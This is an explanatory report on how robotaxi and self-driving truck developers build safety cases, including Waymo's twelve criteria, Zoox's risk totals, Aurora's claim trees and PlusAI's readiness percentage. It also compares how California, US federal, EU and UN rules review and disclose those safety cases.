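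As an invented example, suppose human drivers injure someone once per million miles on slow streets and twice per million on faster roads, and the robotaxis drive 90 per cent of their miles on slow streets. The human benchmark is then (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1 injuries per million miles. If engineers predict 1.0 injury per million miles from the software, 0.2 from vehicle faults and 0.1 from operations, the total is 1.3. The service's predicted injury rate is therefore higher than the benchmark, even though the rate from software alone is lower.

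One strength of this method is that it includes the mechanics and the remote staff, whose mistakes can also cause crashes. Its weakness is that it adds well-measured numbers to rough guesses, and the total doesn't show which is which. Zoox says that its main metric cannot adequately cover rare collision-avoidance situations, so it tests those separately and requires the robotaxi to do at least as well as a normal human driver.

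Hommes told Axios that three million miles of driving now gave Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. That confidence is reasonable for the collision rate, because the fleet has had enough collisions to compare with the forecast. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reported that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March. But three million miles provide almost no check on the fatality figure, which still depends on the simulations and on whatever relationship Zoox assumes between minor crashes and fatal ones.

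### Aurora's tree of claims

Aurora's decision to launch depends on whether it has enough evidence to support each claim in its safety case. The top-level claim in its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this claim into five principles. The vehicle must be proficient at driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to misuse and attack. The company must keep improving the vehicle and must be trustworthy. Engineers break down each principle until they reach claims that a test result or a document can support.

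Aurora asks for two kinds of evidence at the bottom of the tree. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and results. Process evidence shows that staff produced those results with proper rigour and review. A report of a successful braking test would be product evidence, and an internal audit showing that the team followed the approved test procedure would be process evidence.

The framework is general, so for each launch Aurora selects the claims that apply to the particular vehicle, roads and way of operating. According to Aurora (2022), a truck with a human operator at the wheel needed about 200 claims, a truck without one almost 500, and a driverless truck that a customer owns and runs about 550. Removing the operator removes some claims, such as one that only qualified operators can get the keys, but adds many more because the safety case can no longer rely on a person to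 step in.

A team gathers evidence for each claim, and Aurora then assesses whether it is sufficient for that claim in that setting. This makes gaps easier to find than in Zoox's total, because a reviewer can point to the claim that lacks support. However, closing 500 claims does not turn "acceptably safe" into a number. The threshold depends on what Aurora accepts as sufficient evidence for each claim, so a lenient assessor and a strict one could review the same tree of claims and reach different decisions.

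### Who signs off, and what happens when evidence is missing

At Waymo, each of the twelve criteria has an owner, who runs the analysis and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release and sets any limits on mileage and locations. The board also approves the targets before the review starts, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

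Zoox calls its decision "safety clearance", but its published account doesn't identify who grants it. Zoox's job advert *Senior/Staff Safety Research Engineer, Quantitative Risk Assessment* describes a System Design and Mission Assurance team that builds the safety case for each milestone. Another advert, *AV Safety Process & Standards Engineer*, mentions a Safety Review Board but doesn't explain its powers. Aurora also has a Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders and executives, which can approve or reject a safety case.

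| Developer | Who decides | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Safety Board | A safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new vehicle platform |
| Zoox | Not named | A safety-relevant software release, a hardware change or a revised operating procedure |
| Aurora | Safety Review Board | A new vehicle platform or way of operating, such as removing the human operator |

The triggers for Waymo's reviews come from its *Safe to Deploy*. The developer decides what counts as "safety-relevant", which could be a great deal or very little. Aurora's triggers determine when it builds a new safety case, not how much of an existing one it reviews after a software update.

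At Waymo, a requirement that has not passed its tests does not automatically stop a launch. Staff assess how much risk it creates and try to reduce that risk. If the risk stays above "very low", it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline for resolving it, and someone must review and approve it. Waymo therefore appears able to launch with known issues still open. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target would delay approval. They described a more flexible process in 2025, in which no criterion takes formal priority over the others and the decision seldom depends on a single failing indicator. They added that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past.

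Zoox's rule is stricter on paper because the combined risk estimate must meet the target before any change goes on the road. But engineers then have to estimate every risk, even when they have little data on it, such as how often remote staff misread a scene, because leaving a risk out would count it as zero. A cautious estimate would make the target harder to meet and encourage the company to collect better data, while an optimistic one would hide the lack of data. Zoox's account of the method gives no general rule for choosing between them. If the fleet later reveals an unexpected risk, Zoox can restrict, pause or ground it. Three weeks before publishing the framework, Zoox had recalled all 105 robotaxis over a failure to detect smoke, according to The Next Web.

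At Aurora, a claim without enough evidence stays open. Every quarter, the board sees the status of each safety case, including open findings and the assumptions behind the argument. It can then let the planned operation go ahead, restrict it or postpone it. Restrictions make sense if they remove the need for the missing evidence. For example, if Aurora has not shown that a truck copes with heavy rain, the board could keep it off the road when rain is likely. A restriction would be much harder to justify if the missing evidence were about detecting pedestrians.

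Everyone with a vote in these arrangements works for the company that wants to launch. At Waymo, a team of safety specialists separate from the people who run the twelve analyses writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. That should catch some honest mistakes, but these reviewers still work for the developer, as do the in-house assessors that UL 4600 allows.

### What "93.4 per cent ready" can mean

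PlusAI, which makes self-driving software for trucks, publishes a percentage for "Safety Case Readiness". Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that it rose from 90.1 per cent in the second half of 2025 to 93.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. PlusAI plans a commercial launch in 2027. Walford does not explain what the percentage measures. It might be the share of claims with accepted evidence, the share of planned documents finished, or an average that gives some items more weight.

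If the percentage is a share of claims, it can show whether the work is on schedule. At 3.3 percentage points every six months, PlusAI would reach 100 per cent in mid-2027, which fits its plan. This assumes the remaining claims are no harder than the earlier ones, which seems doubtful because teams often finish the easy ones first.

The 93.4 per cent figure is the share of claims that are complete, not how safe the truck is or the chance that it is safe enough. In a safety case with 500 claims, 33 would still be open. They might all concern training records, or one might be the claim that the truck sees pedestrians at night. In the second case, the top-level claim would lack adequate support, however many other claims were complete.

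The percentage can also discourage a company from looking for new hazards. Suppose engineers have closed 467 of 500 claims and then discover a hazard that needs 20 new ones. Readiness falls from 93.4 to 89.8 per cent, although the company now understands its truck better. A company that had promised investors steady progress might therefore search for hazards less thoroughly. An outsider would learn more from a list of the open claims, or at least from the number of claims that PlusAI has added, dropped or reworded since the last report.

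### Safer than which driver?

Under ISO 21448, a developer can justify a risk by comparing its vehicle with human drivers or an established system, or by arguing that reducing the risk further is not feasible, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Comparison with human drivers dominates the public debate, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found it in both UN and EU rules. Koopman and Widen trace its influence to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that authorities should not license automated driving unless it promised less harm than human driving.

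Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for launching autonomous vehicles once they were even 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because waiting for a better vehicle would leave more people to die in ordinary crashes. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure a 10 per cent reduction in deaths early in a deployment. They also object to exposing today's road users to extra danger for the sake of people who might benefit later. The public may want an even higher threshold. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Peng Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take something like a hundredfold improvement.

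All these multiples depend on which human drivers the developer uses for comparison. In NHTSA's 2025 estimates, New Mexico had 1.59 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times Rhode Island's 0.47. Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania had about five times the death rate of the safest. The national average also includes drunk drivers and older cars, since the average American car is about 12 years old. A new robotaxi that drives through a city in fine weather could easily beat that average without driving better than a sober person in a new car. Zoox's weighting by road speed corrects for part of this problem, but not for the age of the cars or the condition of the drivers. Waymo's model driver is attentive and unimpaired, which makes the comparison in that test more demanding.

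Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". A fleet could have 10 per cent fewer deaths than average entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might still be worse than a person driving the same vehicle, but a comparison with average traffic would not show this.

Some researchers accept that a vehicle should be safer than a human driver, but don't think that is enough. They want developers to meet other conditions too, including one against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. In one of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but everyone the vehicles harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Hardly anyone would accept that result despite the fall in deaths.

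Another condition is that the computer must not drive negligently. Koopman (2024) writes in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* that "safe" drivers "don't get free passes to run red lights". A court would not excuse a driver who ran a red light and hit somebody just because they had driven well for 20 years, and Koopman thinks the same should apply to a company with good statistics. His seven conditions also include conforming to industry safety standards and fixing specific defects even when the overall crash rate is good.

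Waymo agrees with much of this. Favarò and colleagues want evidence of both overall crash rates and behaviour in individual situations, and call the choice between them a false one. Their criteria on traffic rules, vulnerable road users and high-severity scenarios cover the concerns behind the school bus and the red light. Waymo differs from Koopman and Widen mainly on what happens when a vehicle does badly on one criterion and well on the others. Koopman and Widen would require the vehicle to meet every condition, while Waymo's board weighs the results together, so a poor result for cyclists could in principle count against a launch without preventing it.

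Zoox counts harm to pedestrians and cyclists in its total, but that harm could rise even as the total falls. Zoox has separate checks that could reveal such a rise. Its rare-scenario tests concentrate on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and it tracks compliance with traffic rules as part of safety clearance. Aurora can make such conditions separate claims in its tree of claims, so that good results elsewhere would not satisfy them.

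Uncertainty raises the threshold further. Suppose a developer predicts that its vehicles will cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, but the true rate could plausibly be twice the prediction. The vehicles might then cause 60 per cent more deaths than human drivers. To be reasonably sure of doing better than human drivers, the developer would need to predict a death rate less than half theirs. Zoox's aim of being "significantly safer" than people leaves room for such a margin, but the company does not define "significantly". Waymo relies partly on gradual rollouts and close monitoring, which limit the harm from a bad prediction but still expose some people to the vehicles before Waymo knows whether its prediction was right.

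Waymo can now compare its predictions with outcomes. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, September 2026). That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Earlier in the year, Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew whether autonomous vehicles in general were safer. Waymo's figures are strong evidence about serious crashes in the places where it operates, but a new developer with different software cannot use them to justify its own launch.

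## What do United States regulators require?

A driverless car needs no federal approval before it goes on the road in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards and can then sell it or put it into service. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can test the vehicle afterwards, investigate defects and order a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags rather than how well software drives. A company that adds an automated driving system to an ordinary car could therefore certify it truthfully without writing a safety case.

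A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards that assume a human driver. Even then, regulators decide whether the vehicle can depart from particular equipment rules, which is a much narrower question than whether its safety case is sound.

Federal guidance from 2017 invites developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment covering twelve subjects, including the operational design domain, cybersecurity and what the vehicle does after a crash. Developers can publish it before launch, and they can describe their testing methods without giving any results. NHTSA does not approve or comment on these documents, and it does not have to check whether they are accurate. It does require crash reports, but these arrive too late to help anyone assess a vehicle before launch.

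### What California asks for

California's rules of 28 April 2026 go much further. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as the manufacturer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that its safety engineering has ensured the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The words "exacerbating injury" would cover a car that hits somebody and then drives on with the person trapped underneath. The developer would have to address that risk even if the car could not have avoided the first injury.

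The manufacturer submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, not the safety case itself. The description must set out the evidence on equipment faults, misjudgements by equipment that works as designed, cybersecurity, the safe running of the vehicles and the risks of machine learning. It must also cover 14 "core safety information elements".

| Core element | What the description covers | Stage |
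|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the vehicles will serve and meet the public, the expected fleet size and the likely hazards | All |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to drive | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Non-proprietary system design | How the key parts of the system interact | All |
| Vehicle integration | Changes to the base vehicle and their effect on its safety features | All |
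| Validation and verification | How the company tests, makes sure tests are finished and deals with failures | All |
| Human-machine interaction | How the vehicle communicates with people where safety depends on it | All |
| Safety management system | Safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, with examples of incidents the company handled | All |
| Fleet operations and maintenance | Damage, inspections and return to service | All |
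| Remote operations | When staff help, what data they see, how they are trained and how long signals take | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Incident response | Plans, practice exercises and investigations | All |
| Response after a crash | Help for the people involved and collection of crash data | All |
| First responders | Safe interaction with police, fire and ambulance crews | Driverless testing and deployment |
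| Cybersecurity | The method for managing security risks that affect safety | All |
| Misuse | Guidance for passengers and the system's response to misuse | Driverless testing and deployment |

Some elements are much more demanding than others. For remote operations, the manufacturer has to give the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and its remote assistants, and describe how it tested that operations can cope with those delays. This requirement addresses some of what UL 4600 leaves unspecified. For validation and verification, the manufacturer has to describe its processes. The rules list things the description "may include", but they don't require acceptance criteria or test results. The manufacturer could include results in its description of the evidence, though the rules don't specify how much detail is enough. A manufacturer can leave out an element that doesn't apply to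 its vehicle if it explains why.

California's rules don't require manufacturers to follow a particular standard. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the rules and answers public comments, points out that no single standard covers the whole safety of an automated driving system. The department wants each manufacturer to explain which standards and methods it used. The core elements come from best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, so developers will probably find them familiar. The industry therefore shaped the questions that the regulator now asks it.

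### A description instead of the evidence

The California DMV originally proposed to require a "completed" safety case accompanied by evidence. It dropped both requirements after interested parties commented. It reasoned that a safety case is never complete because the manufacturer keeps refining it for as long as the system is in use. It also thought that a submission of all the evidence could be "highly technical and voluminous", so the manufacturer only has to explain how its evidence supports the argument.

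The volume of evidence is a real problem. Aurora needed almost 500 claims for a truck without a human operator, and each claim can rest on several test reports. A department that received every report might read very few. But a reviewer who receives only a description depends on the manufacturer's account of its own evidence. In the invented pedestrian example, "track tests with adult-sized and child-sized dummies, by day and night" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal that every dummy stood in plain view. A good reviewer might think to ask about pedestrians hidden by parked vans. The department can request any further information it considers necessary to assess safety, so it can get the test report if somebody realises that it matters.

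The department may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, but it doesn't have to, and the rules let it choose which ones. It argues that evaluating these systems takes the same specialised knowledge as writing rules for them. The experts' contracts require them to keep confidential business information secret, so they can tell the department about a weak argument but can't show the confidential parts to anyone else.

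The third core element, "non-proprietary" system design, narrows the description further. The rules don't define "non-proprietary", but in context it appears to mean an outline of how the hardware, software and supporting systems work together, without the details a company treats as its own property. For example, a manufacturer could explain that a separate computer takes over if the main one fails, without disclosing the code that decides when to switch. For this element, the regulator might therefore see little more than could safely be made public. The other 13 elements don't include the word "non-proprietary", and a manufacturer may well consider some of the information they cover, such as its remote-assistance delays, confidential.

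### Three permits

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without a driver and deployment. A manufacturer must describe its safety case when it first applies for each permit, including the one for testing with a driver. Before any testing on public roads, it must also test the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain as closely as practicable.

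It must then drive a minimum number of miles in autonomous mode before moving to the next stage. The table shows the mileages for vehicles that will operate without a driver. The mileages for deployment come from the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Step | Most vehicles | Low-speed vehicles (up to 25 mph) | Heavy goods vehicles (10,001 lb or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 10,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver, of which up to 400,000 can be outside California |
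| Apply for deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing | 10,000 miles of driverless testing | 500,000 miles with a test driver and 500,000 without, including at least 100,000 driverless miles in California |
| Make a major change to either permit | 25,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 can be outside California |

These distances are far too short to measure the risk of death. A robotaxi developer with no fatal crash in its 100,000 test miles could rule out only death rates above about 2,700 times the 2025 national average. For a truck developer with a million miles, the limit is about 270 times the average. For half of those miles, someone sat in the vehicle to prevent crashes.

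Aurora similarly argued in its comments to the department that mileage is not a reliable sign that a system can drive safely, and that the safety case should be enough for gradual expansions of the operational design domain. Aurora would save money if the department agreed, but the arithmetic supports its argument. The department kept the mileage minimums because it wants manufacturers to have experience of real conditions as complex as those they plan to drive in. That is a reasonable use for the miles, since 50,000 of them should expose common problems such as awkward junctions and confusing roadworks, but manufacturers still have to address rare problems in the safety case.

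California considers a vehicle deployed when members of the public operate it, or when the company sells it, leases it or charges for its services. Before deployment, a manufacturer with a driverless testing permit can send empty vehicles through ordinary traffic, and can carry members of the public if it doesn't charge them. A pedestrian could therefore encounter a car with nobody in it tens of thousands of test miles before its legal deployment. If publication is meant to inform people before they are exposed to that risk, the safety case would have to be published before driverless testing starts.

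### When the safety case has to be updated

A manufacturer has to file a new application, with a new description of its safety case, before it makes certain changes. These are a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, a new vehicle make or model, the removal of a restriction such as "no fog", and an increase in maximum speed of more than 15 mph. For a change to a deployment permit, the California DMV also wants data from road tests or simulation to support the updated safety case.

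Software updates aren't on the list of changes that require a new application. If a developer replaced the software that recognises pedestrians but kept the same cars, streets and hours, its own safety board might treat this as the biggest change of the year, as Waymo's process would probably require, yet the update wouldn't by itself trigger a new application. The speed threshold leaves a similar gap. The invented car from the pedestrian example needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and, with the same response time and brakes, about 28 metres from 40 mph. A 14-metre detection range would no longer be enough at the higher speed, but the increase is exactly 15 mph, so it wouldn't trigger a new application either.

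The department had proposed a stricter rule that would have required manufacturers to submit a modified safety case, with a summary of the changes, within 10 business days of any material change to the core elements. According to the California DMV, commenters said that the meaning of "material" was unclear and that reporting every change could be a burden, given the technical evidence behind each claim. The department then removed the requirement. The first complaint has some force, but the department could have addressed it by defining a material change, for instance as one that makes a claim in the safety case false or requires new evidence for it.

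Testing permits last two years, and the manufacturer must describe its safety case again to renew one. A deployment permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up, so a company that kept the same cars on the same streets could go years without submitting another description. The department says it can ask for one through a "Request for Information", but the rules tie such requests to incidents, such as a collision or a vehicle leaving its operational design domain, so a request may come only after a flaw in the safety case has led to an injury.

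### The standard of "unreasonable risk"

The department approves a deployment application if the manufacturer has submitted everything required and done the testing needed to satisfy the department that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The previous standard was whether the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". The new wording better reflects the fact that some risk always remains. It also matches the top-level claim in Waymo's safety case, which should make it easier for an applicant to show how its argument meets the regulator's standard.

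The rules don't define how much risk is unreasonable. They don't specify a crash rate or whether to compare the vehicle with an average driver, a sober one or no driver at all. Two applicants with very different acceptance criteria could both claim to meet the standard, and the department would have to decide case by case. The department could explain its reasoning when it approves an application, but neither set of rules requires it to.

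The manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe to deploy. Someone at the company signs each plan or report in the application under penalty of perjury, and the department can suspend or revoke a permit if the company submitted incorrect or misleading information. These rules give the company a good reason not to lie, but they do less to address hazards it overlooked by mistake.

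Once the vehicles are running, the California DMV can limit the fleet's size, operating area, hours or conditions, or require a person on board. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood that someone could be severely injured, or an existing severe injury made worse, before an investigation is finished. A manufacturer can demand a hearing if the department refuses, restricts or revokes its permit, but the rules give no such right to a resident who thinks the department was wrong to grant a permit.

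The department relies on the safety case in place of several more specific rules. Commenters proposed a "strike system" under which more than three accidents would lead to a public hearing and possible suspension, and one company asked the department to require weather forecasting in the vehicles. The department rejected both ideas, partly because manufacturers already have to demonstrate safety in their safety cases. It also dropped a plan to make truck developers submit every route they would use, saying it would review the safety case description and operating data instead. It kept one firm limit, barring heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. Because the department uses safety cases in place of rules that the public could read, it matters more whether people outside the department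 can read them.

### What the public can see in California

California doesn't require manufacturers to publish their safety cases or the descriptions they submit, so anyone who wants to read them has to request them. A manufacturer must submit a second version of its application with confidential business information removed, identify what it considers confidential, and justify the redactions. The California DMV says only that this redacted version "may be subject to disclosure under the California Public Records Act", the state's freedom of information law. Confidential business information includes trade secrets and anything else that the law exempts.

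A resident whose request succeeds would therefore get a redacted copy of a description. The manufacturer would have left the evidence and the proprietary parts of the design out of the description, then blacked out anything else it considered confidential. The copy's usefulness would depend on how much the manufacturer redacted and how closely the department checked its reasons. An outsider could still notice a missing hazard if only the test figures were removed, but the document would be almost worthless if the hazards were removed too.

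The rules don't tie disclosure to the approval date either, so the copy could arrive when the cars are already in service. This seems like a missed opportunity, because California already makes the department wait at least 30 days after giving public notice of an application before it can approve a driverless deployment. The rules don't require the notice to include any part of the safety case, but they do require each plan or report in a deployment application to contain a summary of its contents and conclusion that is at least two pages long. If the safety case description counts as one of these reports, as it presumably does, every applicant already has to write something close to an abridged safety case, which the department could easily post with the notice.

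California does make manufacturers publish a different safety document. Before driverless testing, a company must publish a First Responder Interaction Plan and give the web address to the department and to local police and fire agencies at least 10 business days in advance. The plan describes the operational design domain, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to disconnect its power, where rescuers can cut into the body and any special fire hazards. Some of this could help a vandal, but the state evidently decided that firefighters' need for the information outweighed that risk. Publishing a safety argument is less urgent because nobody needs it at the roadside, but the plan shows that California is willing to require publication before driverless testing.

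| Document | Who receives it | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-assessment (federal) | Anyone, if the developer writes one | Whenever the developer chooses | All of it |
| Safety case description (California) | The department, and experts if it consults them | With each permit application and major change | A redacted version, possibly, on request |
| First Responder Interaction Plan (California) | The department, police and other emergency services | Before driverless testing | The published plan |
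| Notice to local authorities (California) | City and county authorities | Before driverless testing and deployment | The rules don't say |

The notice to local authorities lists the roads, the starting date, the hours and a contact person. It doesn't have to include anything from the safety case, so a city might not know why the company thinks the cars are safe on those roads.

The new rules also appear to drop an older requirement that manufacturers give the department a copy of any assessment of their approach to safety that they had publicly disclosed. Dropping it doesn't hide anything, because it only covered documents that were already public. But it gives officials slightly less reason to compare what a company tells the public with what it tells them, and that comparison might have shown whether the public version was more favorable.

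The Final Statement of Reasons leaves unclear whether anyone asked for safety cases to be published. The department received 80 written comments on its first proposal, including submissions from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the Consumer Attorneys of California and San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. Its explanation of the changes to the safety case requirements mentions requests for clarity and complaints about the burden, but no request for publication. The department argued that trade secret law, the exemptions in the records act and the experts' contracts reduce the risk of disclosing confidential information. It did not give a comparable account of how the public would benefit from seeing the documents.

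Manufacturers report operating data separately. During testing, they report mileage, certain system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking every month, and they must explain the cause of system failures in language a non-technical person can understand. Once vehicles are deployed, the reports become quarterly and no longer regularly cover hard braking. Aurora told the department that it supports transparency, but worried that vague definitions would lead the public to misread the figures, and it wanted human drivers' results alongside them. The department narrowed the braking reports to roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph, partly because it was also concerned that counting harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public. The reports therefore leave out hard braking for pedestrians on 25 mph streets, where many pedestrians are.

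### Proposals in Washington

California's rules don't bind a company that operates only in other states, so a national requirement would have to come from NHTSA or Congress. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Applicants would submit independent assessments of their safety processes and then report regularly on their operations. This would go well beyond the self-assessments, because someone other than the developer would have examined the work. But developers that expected a bad assessment, whose safety cases most need outside review, could decline to apply.

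The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) contained a clause on safety cases when it was introduced in the House in 2026. The BUILD America 250 Act has provisions on automated trucks. A substitute amendment replaces the whole text of a bill, so an amended H.R. 7390 could have different requirements from the introduced version. If the law only required developers to write a safety case and keep it on file, the public, and perhaps NHTSA, would know no more than they do now. If developers had to submit it before launch, NHTSA could look for gaps, but the public would see it only if the law also required publication or left it open to records requests.

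Californians could also lose even the redacted description they can now request if Congress adopted a weak national requirement and barred states from adding their own. The California DMV has already changed several of its proposed equipment requirements, including one for an indicator light inside the cabin, partly because vehicle design falls under NHTSA's authority. A safety case is harder to classify as a federal or state matter because it covers both the vehicle's design and how the company runs its fleet.

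## What do Britain, the EU and the UN require?

A manufacturer that wants to sell a driverless vehicle in the EU must first let an official body examine its argument that the vehicle is safe. Britain is setting up its own approval system, and in June 2026 the UN adopted rules that countries can build into their approval systems. Britain's code of practice for trials contains the clearest request for publication, but it is only guidance and covers vehicles that a person still supervises.

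Under the EU's basic procedure, type approval, an authority has to test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The authority can leave the checks to a technical service, a testing organisation that acts on its behalf. Outside review matters most for hazards that the manufacturer overlooked. Under self-certification, an honest company that never considered pedestrians behind parked vans might learn of the hazard from a crash. An outside assessor might identify it before the vehicle is sold, but could overlook it too.

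### The EU

The main EU rules for driverless vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The regulation requires much the same material as a safety case contains, but uses the terms "safety concept" and "safety argumentation".

The manufacturer prepares its documents in three parts. A short information document covers the design, the acceptance criteria, the test results and how uncertain they are. A longer documentation package explains how the system works and why it is safe. The manufacturer gives both to the authority. It keeps the third part, a confidential analysis that includes the hazard analysis and the detailed validation plans and results, but must let the authority inspect it, for example at its engineering offices.

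California accepted a description instead of the full evidence, partly because the full evidence would be too bulky. The EU leaves that evidence with the manufacturer and makes inspecting it a normal part of approval. An assessor could, for example, check the test report to see where the dummies stood in the pedestrian tests.

The authority or technical service makes "targeted spot checks" to see whether the argument is logical and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe. It also runs its own tests, which include trying selected functions on a track, observing the vehicle in real traffic and simulating faults in individual components. The assessors must know the ISO standards on equipment faults and on errors that occur when equipment works as designed.

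Spot checks can miss unsound claims. If an argument rests on 500 claims and five are unsound, an assessor who checks 50 at random has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. A skilled assessor should do better by checking the claims that are hardest to support. The regulation also points assessors to some known problem areas. For instance, the vehicle has to show that it anticipates danger from pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view.

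Unlike California, the EU defines unreasonable risk. It means a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi exactly as dangerous as an ordinary taxi would therefore meet this standard, which is lower than Zoox's aim of being "significantly safer". But the manufacturer must also show that its vehicle does not increase the risk in any safety-relevant scenario, so Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet, which halves total deaths but harms only children at school buses, would fail.

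The scenario test is a good idea but may be hard to apply. Figures on how often human drivers hit someone who steps out from behind a van are probably scarce, and the manufacturer only has to consider accident data "where available". The manufacturer also sets its own acceptance criteria, so the test's strictness depends largely on whether the authority is willing to call them too lenient.

The review continues after approval. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its safety management system, and must show that it carries out periodic independent internal audits. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately. A change to the sensors or their position requires further assessment. A separate UN regulation covers how manufacturers manage software updates, so updates are at least part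 of the approval system. California, by contrast, does not include them in its list of changes that need a new application.

The manufacturer must also report serious crashes without delay, and some other events, such as a vehicle driving outside its operational design domain, within a month. Its yearly report must show that the fleet's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. A developer's safety performance indicators serve a similar purpose, but the yearly report lets an official see whether the forecast was right.

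All these reports go to authorities, and the regulation does not require those authorities to publish the safety argument. The model approval certificate has an annex for the test scenarios and a final judgement, but not for the measurements from each test, which the technical service gives to the authority in a fuller report. The certificate also comes with a list of documents available "upon request", without specifying who may ask. Even a successful request might not produce the hazard analysis, because the manufacturer keeps it. An authority that wanted to inform the public could start with the information document, since it is short and separate from the confidential analysis.

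The EU's small-series scheme also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 autonomous vehicles of each type a year. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 75 million miles, less than the average distance American traffic covers per death. The limit reduces the harm from a bad approval, but it also means that collecting enough crash data to learn much about deaths takes years.

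The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers of vehicles possible only for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h (19 mph). It also extended the manufacturer's responsibility for safety management from its arrangements with suppliers to those with every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the system. The change seems sensible, because when a robotaxi company buys its vehicles from one firm and hires another to run them, there could be serious gaps in safety management between the three.

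Member states can still regulate how fully automated vehicles with EU approval operate in traffic and in local transport services, so EU approval alone does not guarantee that a robotaxi service can start in a particular city. Member states' rules could in principle require safety cases to be published.

### The UN

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. It comes in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is also meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as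 the United States.

Adoption by the UN forum did not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to start adding all or part of the global version to its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it. In the EU, UN regulations become part of type approval as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules, according to the European Commission (2025). China's representative said that China had based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

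The UN rules require manufacturers to make a safety case that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's account of the draft, they must support the case with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. They also need a safety management system with periodic audits.

Where type approval applies, the approval authority or its technical service examines all this. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative said it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country that accepts foreign approvals would therefore depend heavily on how carefully the foreign authority or its technical service did the examination.

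A country without type approval may have nobody to examine the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggested that NHTSA direct an evaluation itself or require one by independent experts.

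Automated vehicles must be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a higher standard than average human driving. But the UN rules don't give a crash rate, and Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to clarify how anyone would measure equivalence if it used the same benchmark. Japan's representative said the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This gives manufacturers room for different designs but leaves a weak reviewer with few fixed thresholds to rely on.

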